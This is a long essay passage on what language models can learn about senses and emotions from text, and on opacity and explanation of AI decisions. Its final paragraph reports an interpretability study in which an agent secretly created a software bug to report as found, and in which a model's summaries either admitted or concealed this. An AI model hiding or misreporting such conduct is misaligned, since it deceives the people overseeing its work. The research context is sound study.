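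Brian Loar argued in *Phenomenal States* (1990) that when Mary first sees red, she comes to think of an old fact in a new way. Suppose a chemist knows that a glass contains H₂O but has never heard the word "water". When she learns the word, she can think a new thought about the glass, though its contents haven't changed. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red, and now she can also think of it as the state she is in. Critics reply that the new way of thinking seems to include something about the experience that the old way left out, which would mean that Mary does learn a new fact.

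These replies have different consequences for a language model. If Mary gained only abilities, developers can give a model at least one of them, because a model with a camera can learn to recognize red. If she gained only a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, her decisions needn't have been any worse before she left the room. She could have chosen the colour of a warning sign as well as anyone, since she knew exactly how people react to red.

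Mary knew every physical fact about colour, but a model has only what people happened to write down. When knowledge is incomplete, having an experience is also a way of learning facts about it. Someone with a bad hip learns within a week which chairs are bearable, even if nobody has written this down. So a model's lack of sensations could lead to bad advice even if all facts are physical, because it leaves the model with fewer ordinary facts.

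### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make someone born blind understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much 20 adults blind from birth knew about how animals look, and compared them with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35.

In the main task, blind and sighted participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers worked out how often members of each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only at 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put pigs with flamingos because both are pink, and pandas with zebras. The blind participants'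 piles showed no such groups.

When the sighted participants labelled their piles, they agreed far more on words for colours than on words for shapes or textures, yet the blind participants knew least about colour. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because then they should know most about what sighted people find easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, the blind participants judged bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. An animal's kind is a good guide to its shape and skin but a poor guide to its colour, since crows and swans are both birds but usually differ in colour.

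The inference from kind fits the data well, but the case against descriptions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured how easily people can name animals' colours, not how often they do. People rarely need to say that elephants are grey, and the reporting bias that keeps obvious facts out of writing presumably affects conversation too.

Blind people's knowledge of size was also broadly accurate but less accurate in detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted people in this study both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people ranked bears as larger than cows. Similarly, text-only and image models agree on broad categories but differ on which items within them are most alike.

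Xie and Alanwar compare a text-only language model to a person born blind. The comparison is too generous to the model, because a blind person has stroked a cat, heard a dog bark, felt the sun on her arm and bumped into furniture. She learns a good deal about shape, size and texture by touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people acted out the use of things they could handle as often as sighted people did. The two groups differed most over animals. Colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, but she still knows from her other senses what it is for a sensation to be strong or faint. Studies of blind people therefore show that language combined with other senses and a body can convey a lot about appearance, but they can't show that language is enough by itself.

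In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, in which having many colours would help only one object serve its purpose. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher estimates for that object. The estimates of a separate sighted group correlated on average at 0.72 with those of an individual sighted person and at 0.59 with those of an individual blind person. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individuals, whether blind or sighted.

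A finer measure is the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book got than the manual. GPT-4's differences correlated with the blind group's at 0.60, but their correlation with the sighted group's, 0.23, was too low to distinguish from chance. Language evidently contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are, and sighted people also draw on having seen them.

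When the researchers asked for reasons, blind participants talked about what the colours were for. One said that bright colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4's reason for its answer about the manual began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". This imitates the way sighted people justify such guesses, but it can't be an accurate account of how GPT-4 reached its answer, because GPT-4 had never seen a manual.

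### How close language models get to human ratings

Earlier work had found that text preserves some of the relations among colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Søgaard and colleagues, 2021) compared how text-only models of that period arranged colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

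*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to hearing and taste. The researchers described two stimuli to a model in text and asked it to rate how similar they were. They described colours, for example, by their web codes, such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

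| What people compared | Items | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because agreement between two halves of the human group was only 0.46. Like people, the models rated notes exactly an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. When asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided what English speakers call blue into a darker and a lighter colour, as Russian speakers do.

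The three best results are all for qualities that have a numerical scale. A person who had never heard a sound could learn from a music textbook that an octave doubles the frequency and that notes an octave apart sound alike. The match was much weaker for timbre, which has no similar scale for how close an oboe is to a clarinet. All of these results concern relations between qualities, and these relations don't determine what any of the colours looks like, just as the distances between three towns don't determine where the towns are.

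Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on the same scales that thousands of people had already used to rate them. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, did not directly mention the senses. Six measured how much people experience something through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. For example, a rater might have to say how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

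The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's ratings at least as much as other people's did. Across the seven non-sensory scales, the four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons. They passed only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those passes came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because people describe movements less often, or because knowledge of them depends more on having a body.

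Text can still give a model concepts arranged in a broadly human way, even where its ratings of smell or movement are poor. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the text-trained model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. They also used its internal states to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, against 33% for guessing and 43% for an older set of word vectors.

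### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't bring up

In the rating studies, researchers tell the model which sense or feeling to consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested models without that cue in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 293 abstract nouns such as "justice" and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. People had done the same task in an earlier study. The researchers sorted every answer into one of four categories: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, or association with other words. They could then compare the mix of categories in people's and models' answers for each noun.

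The best model's mix of answer types correlated with people's at about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. Models gave many more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. In a second experiment with 236 other abstract words, the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. A model had sorted the answers into types, but the scores barely changed when the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand.

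When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named qualities, including emotion, colour and self-motion, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. So most of the information is in the models, but they don't use it unless asked. This may be partly because developers train models to answer like reference works, which would make a definition of "justice" more likely than a memory of being treated unfairly. If so, the experiment measures how models habitually answer as well as how they represent concepts.

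People may also fail to use a fact they have only been told, even when it is relevant. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar common objects were. This was true even of blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow.

### Whether images, training or prompts close the gap

Xu, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had learned from images, improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision. How closely a scale was tied to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and about 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Marjieh and colleagues found no such pattern in similarity ratings. GPT-4's advantage over the older models was similar for colour (0.15) and pitch (0.16), and pictures can't have helped it with pitch.

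Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a better control in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, comparing four language models with versions that other developers had built from them by adding training on images. The test had 1,400 written questions that people can answer by imagining a scene, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Training on images raised the average score by only 2.32 percentage points. The best of all the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, against 86% for people. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the small difference within the pairs suggests that training a finished language model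 on images adds little to its knowledge of bodies and space.

Training on people's ratings has a far larger effect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly English words relate to the senses and movement. On new words, the match between how the model and people arrange concepts rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match on English words to 0.577 and also improved the model's ratings for movement, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses. Training on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge hardly improved the model's ratings.

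That last result suggests caution about the first. A model that learns to predict ratings has learned more facts about what people experience, but in a form that may help mainly with ratings. The ratings are also another written record of human experience. Wu and colleagues have shown that a better record can fill gaps that ordinary writing leaves, but the training didn't give the model a sense of smell.

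Simple prompts can also help. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked text-only models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described, and to write about it. As a model wrote, its internal activity became more like that of an image model if the prompt mentioned seeing, and more like that of a sound model if it mentioned hearing. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the match with the image model, so the improvement depended on details that suited the scene. A model also answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and telling it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14.

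The prompt got the model to use what it had already learned from text, without giving it new information about any picture. The models in *The Grounding Gap* failed to do this by themselves. Developers or users can therefore reduce that part of the problem with little effort if they know which sense or feeling to ask about.

### Understanding emotions and having them

People often write about their feelings, so models should learn more from text about fear than about how to move a hip. Xu, Peng and colleagues' results fit this expectation. When models rated words, their ratings of pleasantness and excitement were among those closest to human ratings.

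Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro tested emotional understanding more directly in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025). They gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use on people. A typical question describes a man whose colleague has taken credit for his idea and asks what the man should do. The preferred answer is to talk to his manager rather than start a quarrel or resent it in silence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first validated the tests.

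Some of the questions could have been in the models' training data. But ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people who took the old and new versions found them about equally difficult. Writing a usable question requires knowing which wrong answers will tempt people, so memory of the old tests is unlikely to fully explain the models' performance.

These tests measure knowledge of facts about emotions, such as what usually causes and calms them. A person could score well while feeling nothing for anyone. The questions are also explicitly about emotion and come with a list of possible answers, much like the rating task in which models do well. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a patient's fear in a question about physiotherapy.

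Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found patterns of internal activity that represent emotion concepts and report that these patterns influence what the model does. *The Grounding Gap* includes a small experiment of the same type on Google's open Gemma models. Strengthening an internal feature linked to a category such as inner states made the model list more properties from that category. Interventions like these show that the concepts affect the model's behavior.

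These patterns don't show that the model feels anything. A network that has to predict what frightened people write will do better if it represents fear and uses that representation to predict the next words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* similarly suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, so they may naturally develop machinery that emulates emotions. We should expect to find such patterns whether or not the model has feelings, so finding them barely changes how likely it is that the model has them. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, adds that it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

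A representation of fear can also concern the user, a character in a story or the assistant that the model has learned to portray. A novelist may be calm while she writes a convincing scene of panic, even though her concept of panic shapes every sentence.

### Do good decisions need feelings?

One argument suggests that a system without feelings will decide badly however much it knows about them. Antonio Damasio made it in *Descartes' Error* (1994), drawing on patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. One of them, whom he calls Elliot, had lost tissue there because of a tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and knowledge of social rules. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, lost his job, and put his savings into a venture that his friends had warned him about. He described all this without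 any sign of distress. Damasio's argument can be put in four steps:

1. Most real decisions have too many options and consequences to work through one by one.
2. Healthy people narrow them down with the help of bodily feelings, such as unease at an option that resembles one that went badly before.
3. Patients like Elliot keep their knowledge and intelligence but lose these feelings, and they decide badly.
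4. Therefore knowledge and intelligence are not enough for good decisions, which also need feelings.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with a card game in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). Players take 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, so ten cards lose $250. Every card in the other two decks pays only $50, but penalties total $250 per ten cards, so ten cards gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while the patients kept choosing the losing decks.

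In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), the same group measured how much players' skin sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it, but the patients did not. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them, which is evidence that knowledge alone wasn't enough.

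Critics have given other explanations for nearly all of this. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that by the time players chose well, they could usually explain why, so they needn't have relied on an unconscious bodily signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to make the losses come sooner, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people, which suggests that their difficulty may have been in changing their minds. Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal cord injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, played normally. Damasio can reply that the brain may simulate the bodily signal, but this makes his hypothesis harder to test.

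The criticisms do not explain Elliot's troubles, and feelings may well guide most human decisions. But Damasio's argument is about a human brain that has lost a part it normally relies on. A car stops if its fuel pump is removed, but that does not show that an electric car needs one. To apply Damasio's conclusion to a language model, we would need a reason to think that only feelings can do what they do for people.

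In the card game, at least, something much simpler can do it. Suppose a program keeps a number V for each deck and updates it after every card that pays or costs an amount r:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

The program usually takes the deck with the highest V and occasionally tries another. Like a healthy player, it will probably prefer the bad decks until the first large penalties. After enough cards, V will hover around −25 for a bad deck and +25 for a good one, and the program will mostly choose well. Playing well requires past outcomes to affect later choices, and the program uses a number for this where people may use feelings. Reinforcement learning trains language models on the same general principle, though the values are spread across the weights instead of stored in a table.

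The program does depend on feelings in one respect. Someone had to decide that r should stand for money, and money matters to people because of what they want and what they can suffer. No one has defined an r for the hip patient. Surgery may relieve the pain, but it would mean weeks on crutches and a small risk of serious harm, and how these compare depends on how bad each would be for this patient. To make the comparison, a model needs accurate information about the person who feels the pain, but it doesn't need to feel pain itself.

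### Where the missing knowledge could do harm

A language model's lack of senses and feelings should do little harm where researchers have already measured the relevant experience. A model can use the finding that a drug makes three in ten patients sick without ever having felt sick, and oncologists usually rely on such findings too.

Advice about movement is riskier, because models' ratings matched people's least on movement and writing records the least about it. A model might recommend an exercise that suits a stiff hip in general but is impossible for someone who can't kneel, or tell a patient to sleep in a position that nobody could hold for long. A person would often notice the mistake when they started to make the movement.

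Open questions carry a different risk. Someone who asks a model whether to have an operation hasn't asked it to consider how frightened she is or how three months of broken sleep have affected her. If models behave as they did in *The Grounding Gap*, they will tend to leave these things out, even though they could discuss them sensibly if she raised them. Patients who find it hard to talk about their feelings would get the least complete advice. A clinic could reduce the problem by having the model ask every patient about pain, sleep and fear.

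The hardest decisions depend on how strongly one person feels something. Models learn what is typical, and a patient whose pain is far worse than her scan suggests is unusual. The surgeon can't feel that pain either, but she can watch the patient get out of a chair and notice that the patient has stopped talking. One patient in the hip study had an operation that three of the models eventually advised against. Fan and colleagues suspect that the surgeons operated partly because of how bad the pain was. If so, they acted on something they could observe but that was barely in the record.

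## What it means to understand a decision

A patient who asks her surgeon "Why did you operate?" may want to know what led the surgeon to operate, whether the operation was a good idea, what would have changed the surgeon's mind, or which patients the surgeon generally operates on. People can ask the same four questions about a machine's decision. A refused loan shows the differences well because its numbers are easier to follow than the medical details of an operation.

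### Four answers about one refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever the applicant's monthly debt payments come to more than 40% of her monthly income. One applicant's file lists an income of $3,000 and payments of $1,350. The bank could answer her "why?" in four ways:

- The mechanism: the software divided 1,350 by 3,000, got 0.45, found that this was more than 0.40 and issued a refusal.
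- The justification: in the bank's records, 12 in 100 borrowers above the 40% line failed to repay, against 4 in 100 below it, and a loan she can't repay would hurt her as well as the bank.
- What would have changed it: an income of at least $3,375, or payments of at most $1,200.
- The general rule: the bank refuses everyone whose payments exceed 40% of income.

Now suppose that her payslip shows $3,600 and a clerk mistyped it. Her true ratio is 37.5%. The bank can still state the general rule accurately, since it hasn't changed. But the justification no longer holds, because she belongs in the group where only 4 in 100 borrowers fail to repay. The advice to earn $375 more is useless, because she already earns $600 more than the clerk entered. Only an account of the mechanism that includes the income figure the software used would reveal the mistake.

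Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that someone who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants to know what justifies the rejection, not only what caused it. She may suspect that the bank used the wrong criteria, such as her nationality. He thinks the aim for now is for the people using an AI system to be able to explain their decisions, not for the software to explain itself.

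The bank can often find out what would have changed a decision by rerunning the application with different figures, without knowing the mechanism. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended explanations of this type in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The same method could help with the hip patient for whom three models switched to conservative treatment once they had the medical record. Someone could delete one section of the record at a time and see when the recommendation switched back. That might identify the patient's age as the detail that mattered, but it wouldn't show how the models used it, or whether they were right to.

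### Opaque to whom, and for what

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The same refusal can therefore be opaque to the applicant but not to the programmer, and it can stop being opaque to the applicant once she sees the rule and the figures.

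Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this definition doesn't settle which steps are relevant. The loan software can be described coarsely, as doing one division and one comparison, or finely, as performing a long series of operations on binary digits, which the applicant doesn't need to know about. Relevance can't depend only on what interests each person, because then a process would count as transparent to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

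Stating a purpose avoids the problem. If the purpose is to check whether the bank used the right income, the income figure is relevant even if the applicant isn't curious about it. Opacity is then relative to a person and a purpose. It also comes in degrees. Beisbart proposes that a computer simulation is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is secrecy, as when a bank hides its lending rule from competitors or from applicants who might exploit it. The second is lack of training, as when the bank publishes its code but the applicant can't read code. The third is the nature of machine learning. A network trained on thousands of past loans may combine its inputs in ways that even its engineers can't put into human terms. Disclosure removes secrecy,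 and a course or an expert adviser can make up for lack of training, but neither helps much with the third source. Müller similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, where the bank could find out the reasons but doesn't tell the customer, from "standard" opacity, where even the bank's experts can't find them out.

Suppose the bank replaced its rule with a language model that has seven billion weights, and published every one of them. The network would no longer be secret, though the training data might be. Someone who read one weight per second without a break would finish in about 222 years and still not know why the bank had refused the applicant, because the effect of any one weight depends on a vast number of others. Publishing the weights would, however, let outsiders run probes and interventions on the model.

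Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant steps. He was thinking of scientific simulations, which involve more computation than any person or group could reproduce. Beisbart gives a mathematical example, the proof that four colours are enough for any map. In part of the proof, a computer checks more than 1,000 configurations, which no person could do by hand in a reasonable time. People can still know a great deal about an essentially opaque process. Mathematicians know exactly what the computer was checking and why it mattered, whereas no one knows this much about most of a language model's computation.

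*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that language models are opaque both in practice and in principle. They are opaque in practice because a model has too many connections to examine, and its developers may replace it before anyone has finished. They are opaque in principle because training settles part of how a model works without anyone overseeing the process or necessarily knowing the result. The second claim is harder to accept, because people may still be able to discover a pattern that nobody chose. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the preeclampsia patterns, although such methods still leave most of a model's computation unexplained.

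Müller also describes a "deep" opacity of data rather than of networks. No analyst can tell what future methods will extract from the bank's records, or whether combining supposedly anonymous records with another dataset will identify the applicant. Even if she fully understood why the bank refused her, she might still not know what she had agreed to when she handed over her data.

### Readable models and added explanations

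The 40% rule is a readable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to decision. A bank that uses an unreadable network can add an explanation afterwards, usually by fitting a second, simpler model to the network's decisions. The explanation might be that the network refused the applicant because her payments were above 40% of her income. Even if the second model fits the network's decisions well, the network may have reached them in some other way.

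Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. An added explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because then a lender could use the explanation instead. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the lender can check whether the two agree about a particular applicant. The more serious problem is that they can agree for different reasons.

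Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of a program that doesn't. Her reply concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores, and it leaves open whether the program's effects on Black and white defendants are fair.

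Complicated models also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks independently get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. With two entries, the chance of an error is about 2%. She also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. A judge who can't read the model can't see this omission, and may assume that the program has already counted the seriousness of the crime.

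Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped far more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

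Her argument is persuasive for the loan as described so far, but much weaker for data without meaningful columns, such as images. She accepts that deep networks have brought large gains in accuracy on images, where readability is also harder to define. Suppose the applicant attaches a letter explaining that she was ill last year and starts a better-paid job in March. No short list of rules can match a language model at interpreting such letters, or at most of the other tasks people give language models.

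The bank could still divide up the work. A language model could extract the income and the debt from the applicant's documents, she could check both figures, and the 40% rule could make the decision. The unreadable part would then produce only something that a person can verify. This arrangement doesn't help if the bank wants to know whether her letter is *convincing*, because then interpreting the letter is most of the decision.

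### How well people explain themselves

A loan officer who found the letter unconvincing might also struggle to say why. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were all identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

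In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The eight pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said, for example, that their mothers used Tide. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave a related answer would presumably have given it anyway.

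Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that helps show where such explanations come from. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and estimated how each fact had affected their judgements. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgement.

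| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' estimates with the real effects | Correlation of readers' estimates with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much readers liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

With only five facts, the correlations are imprecise, but the readers clearly had no advantage over the outsiders. The readers were accurate about intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared beliefs about what influences people. These beliefs are poor for liking but fairly good for intelligence, because people know that academic results are supposed to count.

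In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Even on the most generous count, people noticed only about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

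These experiments show that people can give a sincere and plausible explanation that doesn't describe how they decided. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because most of the choices were trivial and Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson also cite studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different factors, probably because their training had taught them what weights to use. A loan officer who applies the 40% rule can likewise explain her refusal correctly, but she is less likely to know that she judged the letter harshly because the previous applicant's was excellent.

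*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Position caused many of the choices, perhaps by making the last pair seem finer. A shopper who says "these seemed finer" could then be correctly reporting the process as she experienced it, without knowing the cause. This is a reasonable defense of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know the cause.

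An explanation can also justify a decision even if it wasn't the actual reason for it. If the officer says that the applicant's payments are too high, the bank can check this against the payslip and the rule, whatever her actual reasoning was. But a valid justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose she refuses applicants with foreign accents when their payments reach 41% of income but makes exceptions for everyone else. Each refusal is correct under the rule, so only comparing many applicants would reveal the discrimination.

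### Fully, sufficiently and not at all

How well someone understands a decision depends on which questions she needs to answer about it. For a stated purpose, she understands the decision:

- *fully*, if she can correctly answer every question about it that bears on the purpose;
- *sufficiently*, if she can answer enough of them to achieve the purpose, and what she doesn't know is unlikely to change what she should do;
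- *not at all*, if her answers are no better than those of someone who knows only the outcome and what kind of decision it was.

The baseline in the last definition comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who proposed that people's reports count as awareness only if they are more accurate than an outside observer's.

| Purpose | What would be sufficient for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| The applicant wants to find a mistake in her data | The figures the bank used, which she can compare with her own documents |
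| She wants to qualify next year | The income or debt at which the answer would change |
| An inspector wants to know whether the bank disadvantages women | The rule, and the decisions and figures for a large number of men and women |
| An engineer wants to prevent similar mistakes | The path from the payslip to the refusal, including the clerk's typing |

A letter that says only "the system has declined your application" helps none of these people understand the decision. If the bank used the network with seven billion weights, even its engineers wouldn't fully understand the refusal well enough to repair the network. The applicant could still understand it well enough to correct her income, as long as the bank showed her the $3,000 and ran her application again with the right figure.

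## Whether shared concepts make a model's decisions understandable

Suppose that the bank's seven-billion-weight network is a language model, and that it refused the applicant after reading her letter about last year's illness and the job she starts in March. It learned words like "debt", "illness" and "salary" from people who use them much as she does. She might therefore expect its decisions to be easier to understand than those of a system that had learned only from numbers. The reasoning behind that expectation goes like this:

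1. The model learned its concepts from human writing.
2. So its concepts are largely ours.
3. It computes its decisions with those concepts.
4. We can understand anything that a system computes with our concepts.
5. Therefore we can understand its decisions.

The first premise is nearly true, since the concepts a model needs for reading a letter come mostly from text.

Whether the second premise is true depends on how much disagreement "largely" allows. Models seem to differ from people mainly in detail, much as text models differ from image models. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which models' arrangements of words reproduced the boundaries of human categories but lost fine distinctions that people keep. The bank's model might classify the same conditions as illnesses as the applicant would, but treat a broken leg and recurring depression as more alike than she would. "You were ill last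 year" would then be an explanation in her own words, but she could still misjudge what the model would have done if her illness had been different.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The word directions that Murphy and Brostow matched between models come from this work.

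The method starts from small changes. If researchers nudge a model's internal activity h at some layer, the activity at the last layer shifts too, both for the current word and for later ones. The shift depends on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts. That gave them one matrix J for each layer, which describes the typical effect of a nudge. They then applied W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token:

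scores = W · norm(J h)

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activity with an "ant" part, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swapping the hidden concept produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

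The word directions make up only a small part of what a model represents. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each item into a part built from word directions, which accounted for 6 or 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

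One of their training experiments comes closer to a decision than naming a sport does. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, asking it to summarize work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one to report. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). When they suppressed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The honest summaries evidently depended on concepts that have ordinary names. In a second test, of deceptive role-play, the same kind of suppression reversed only part of the improvement.

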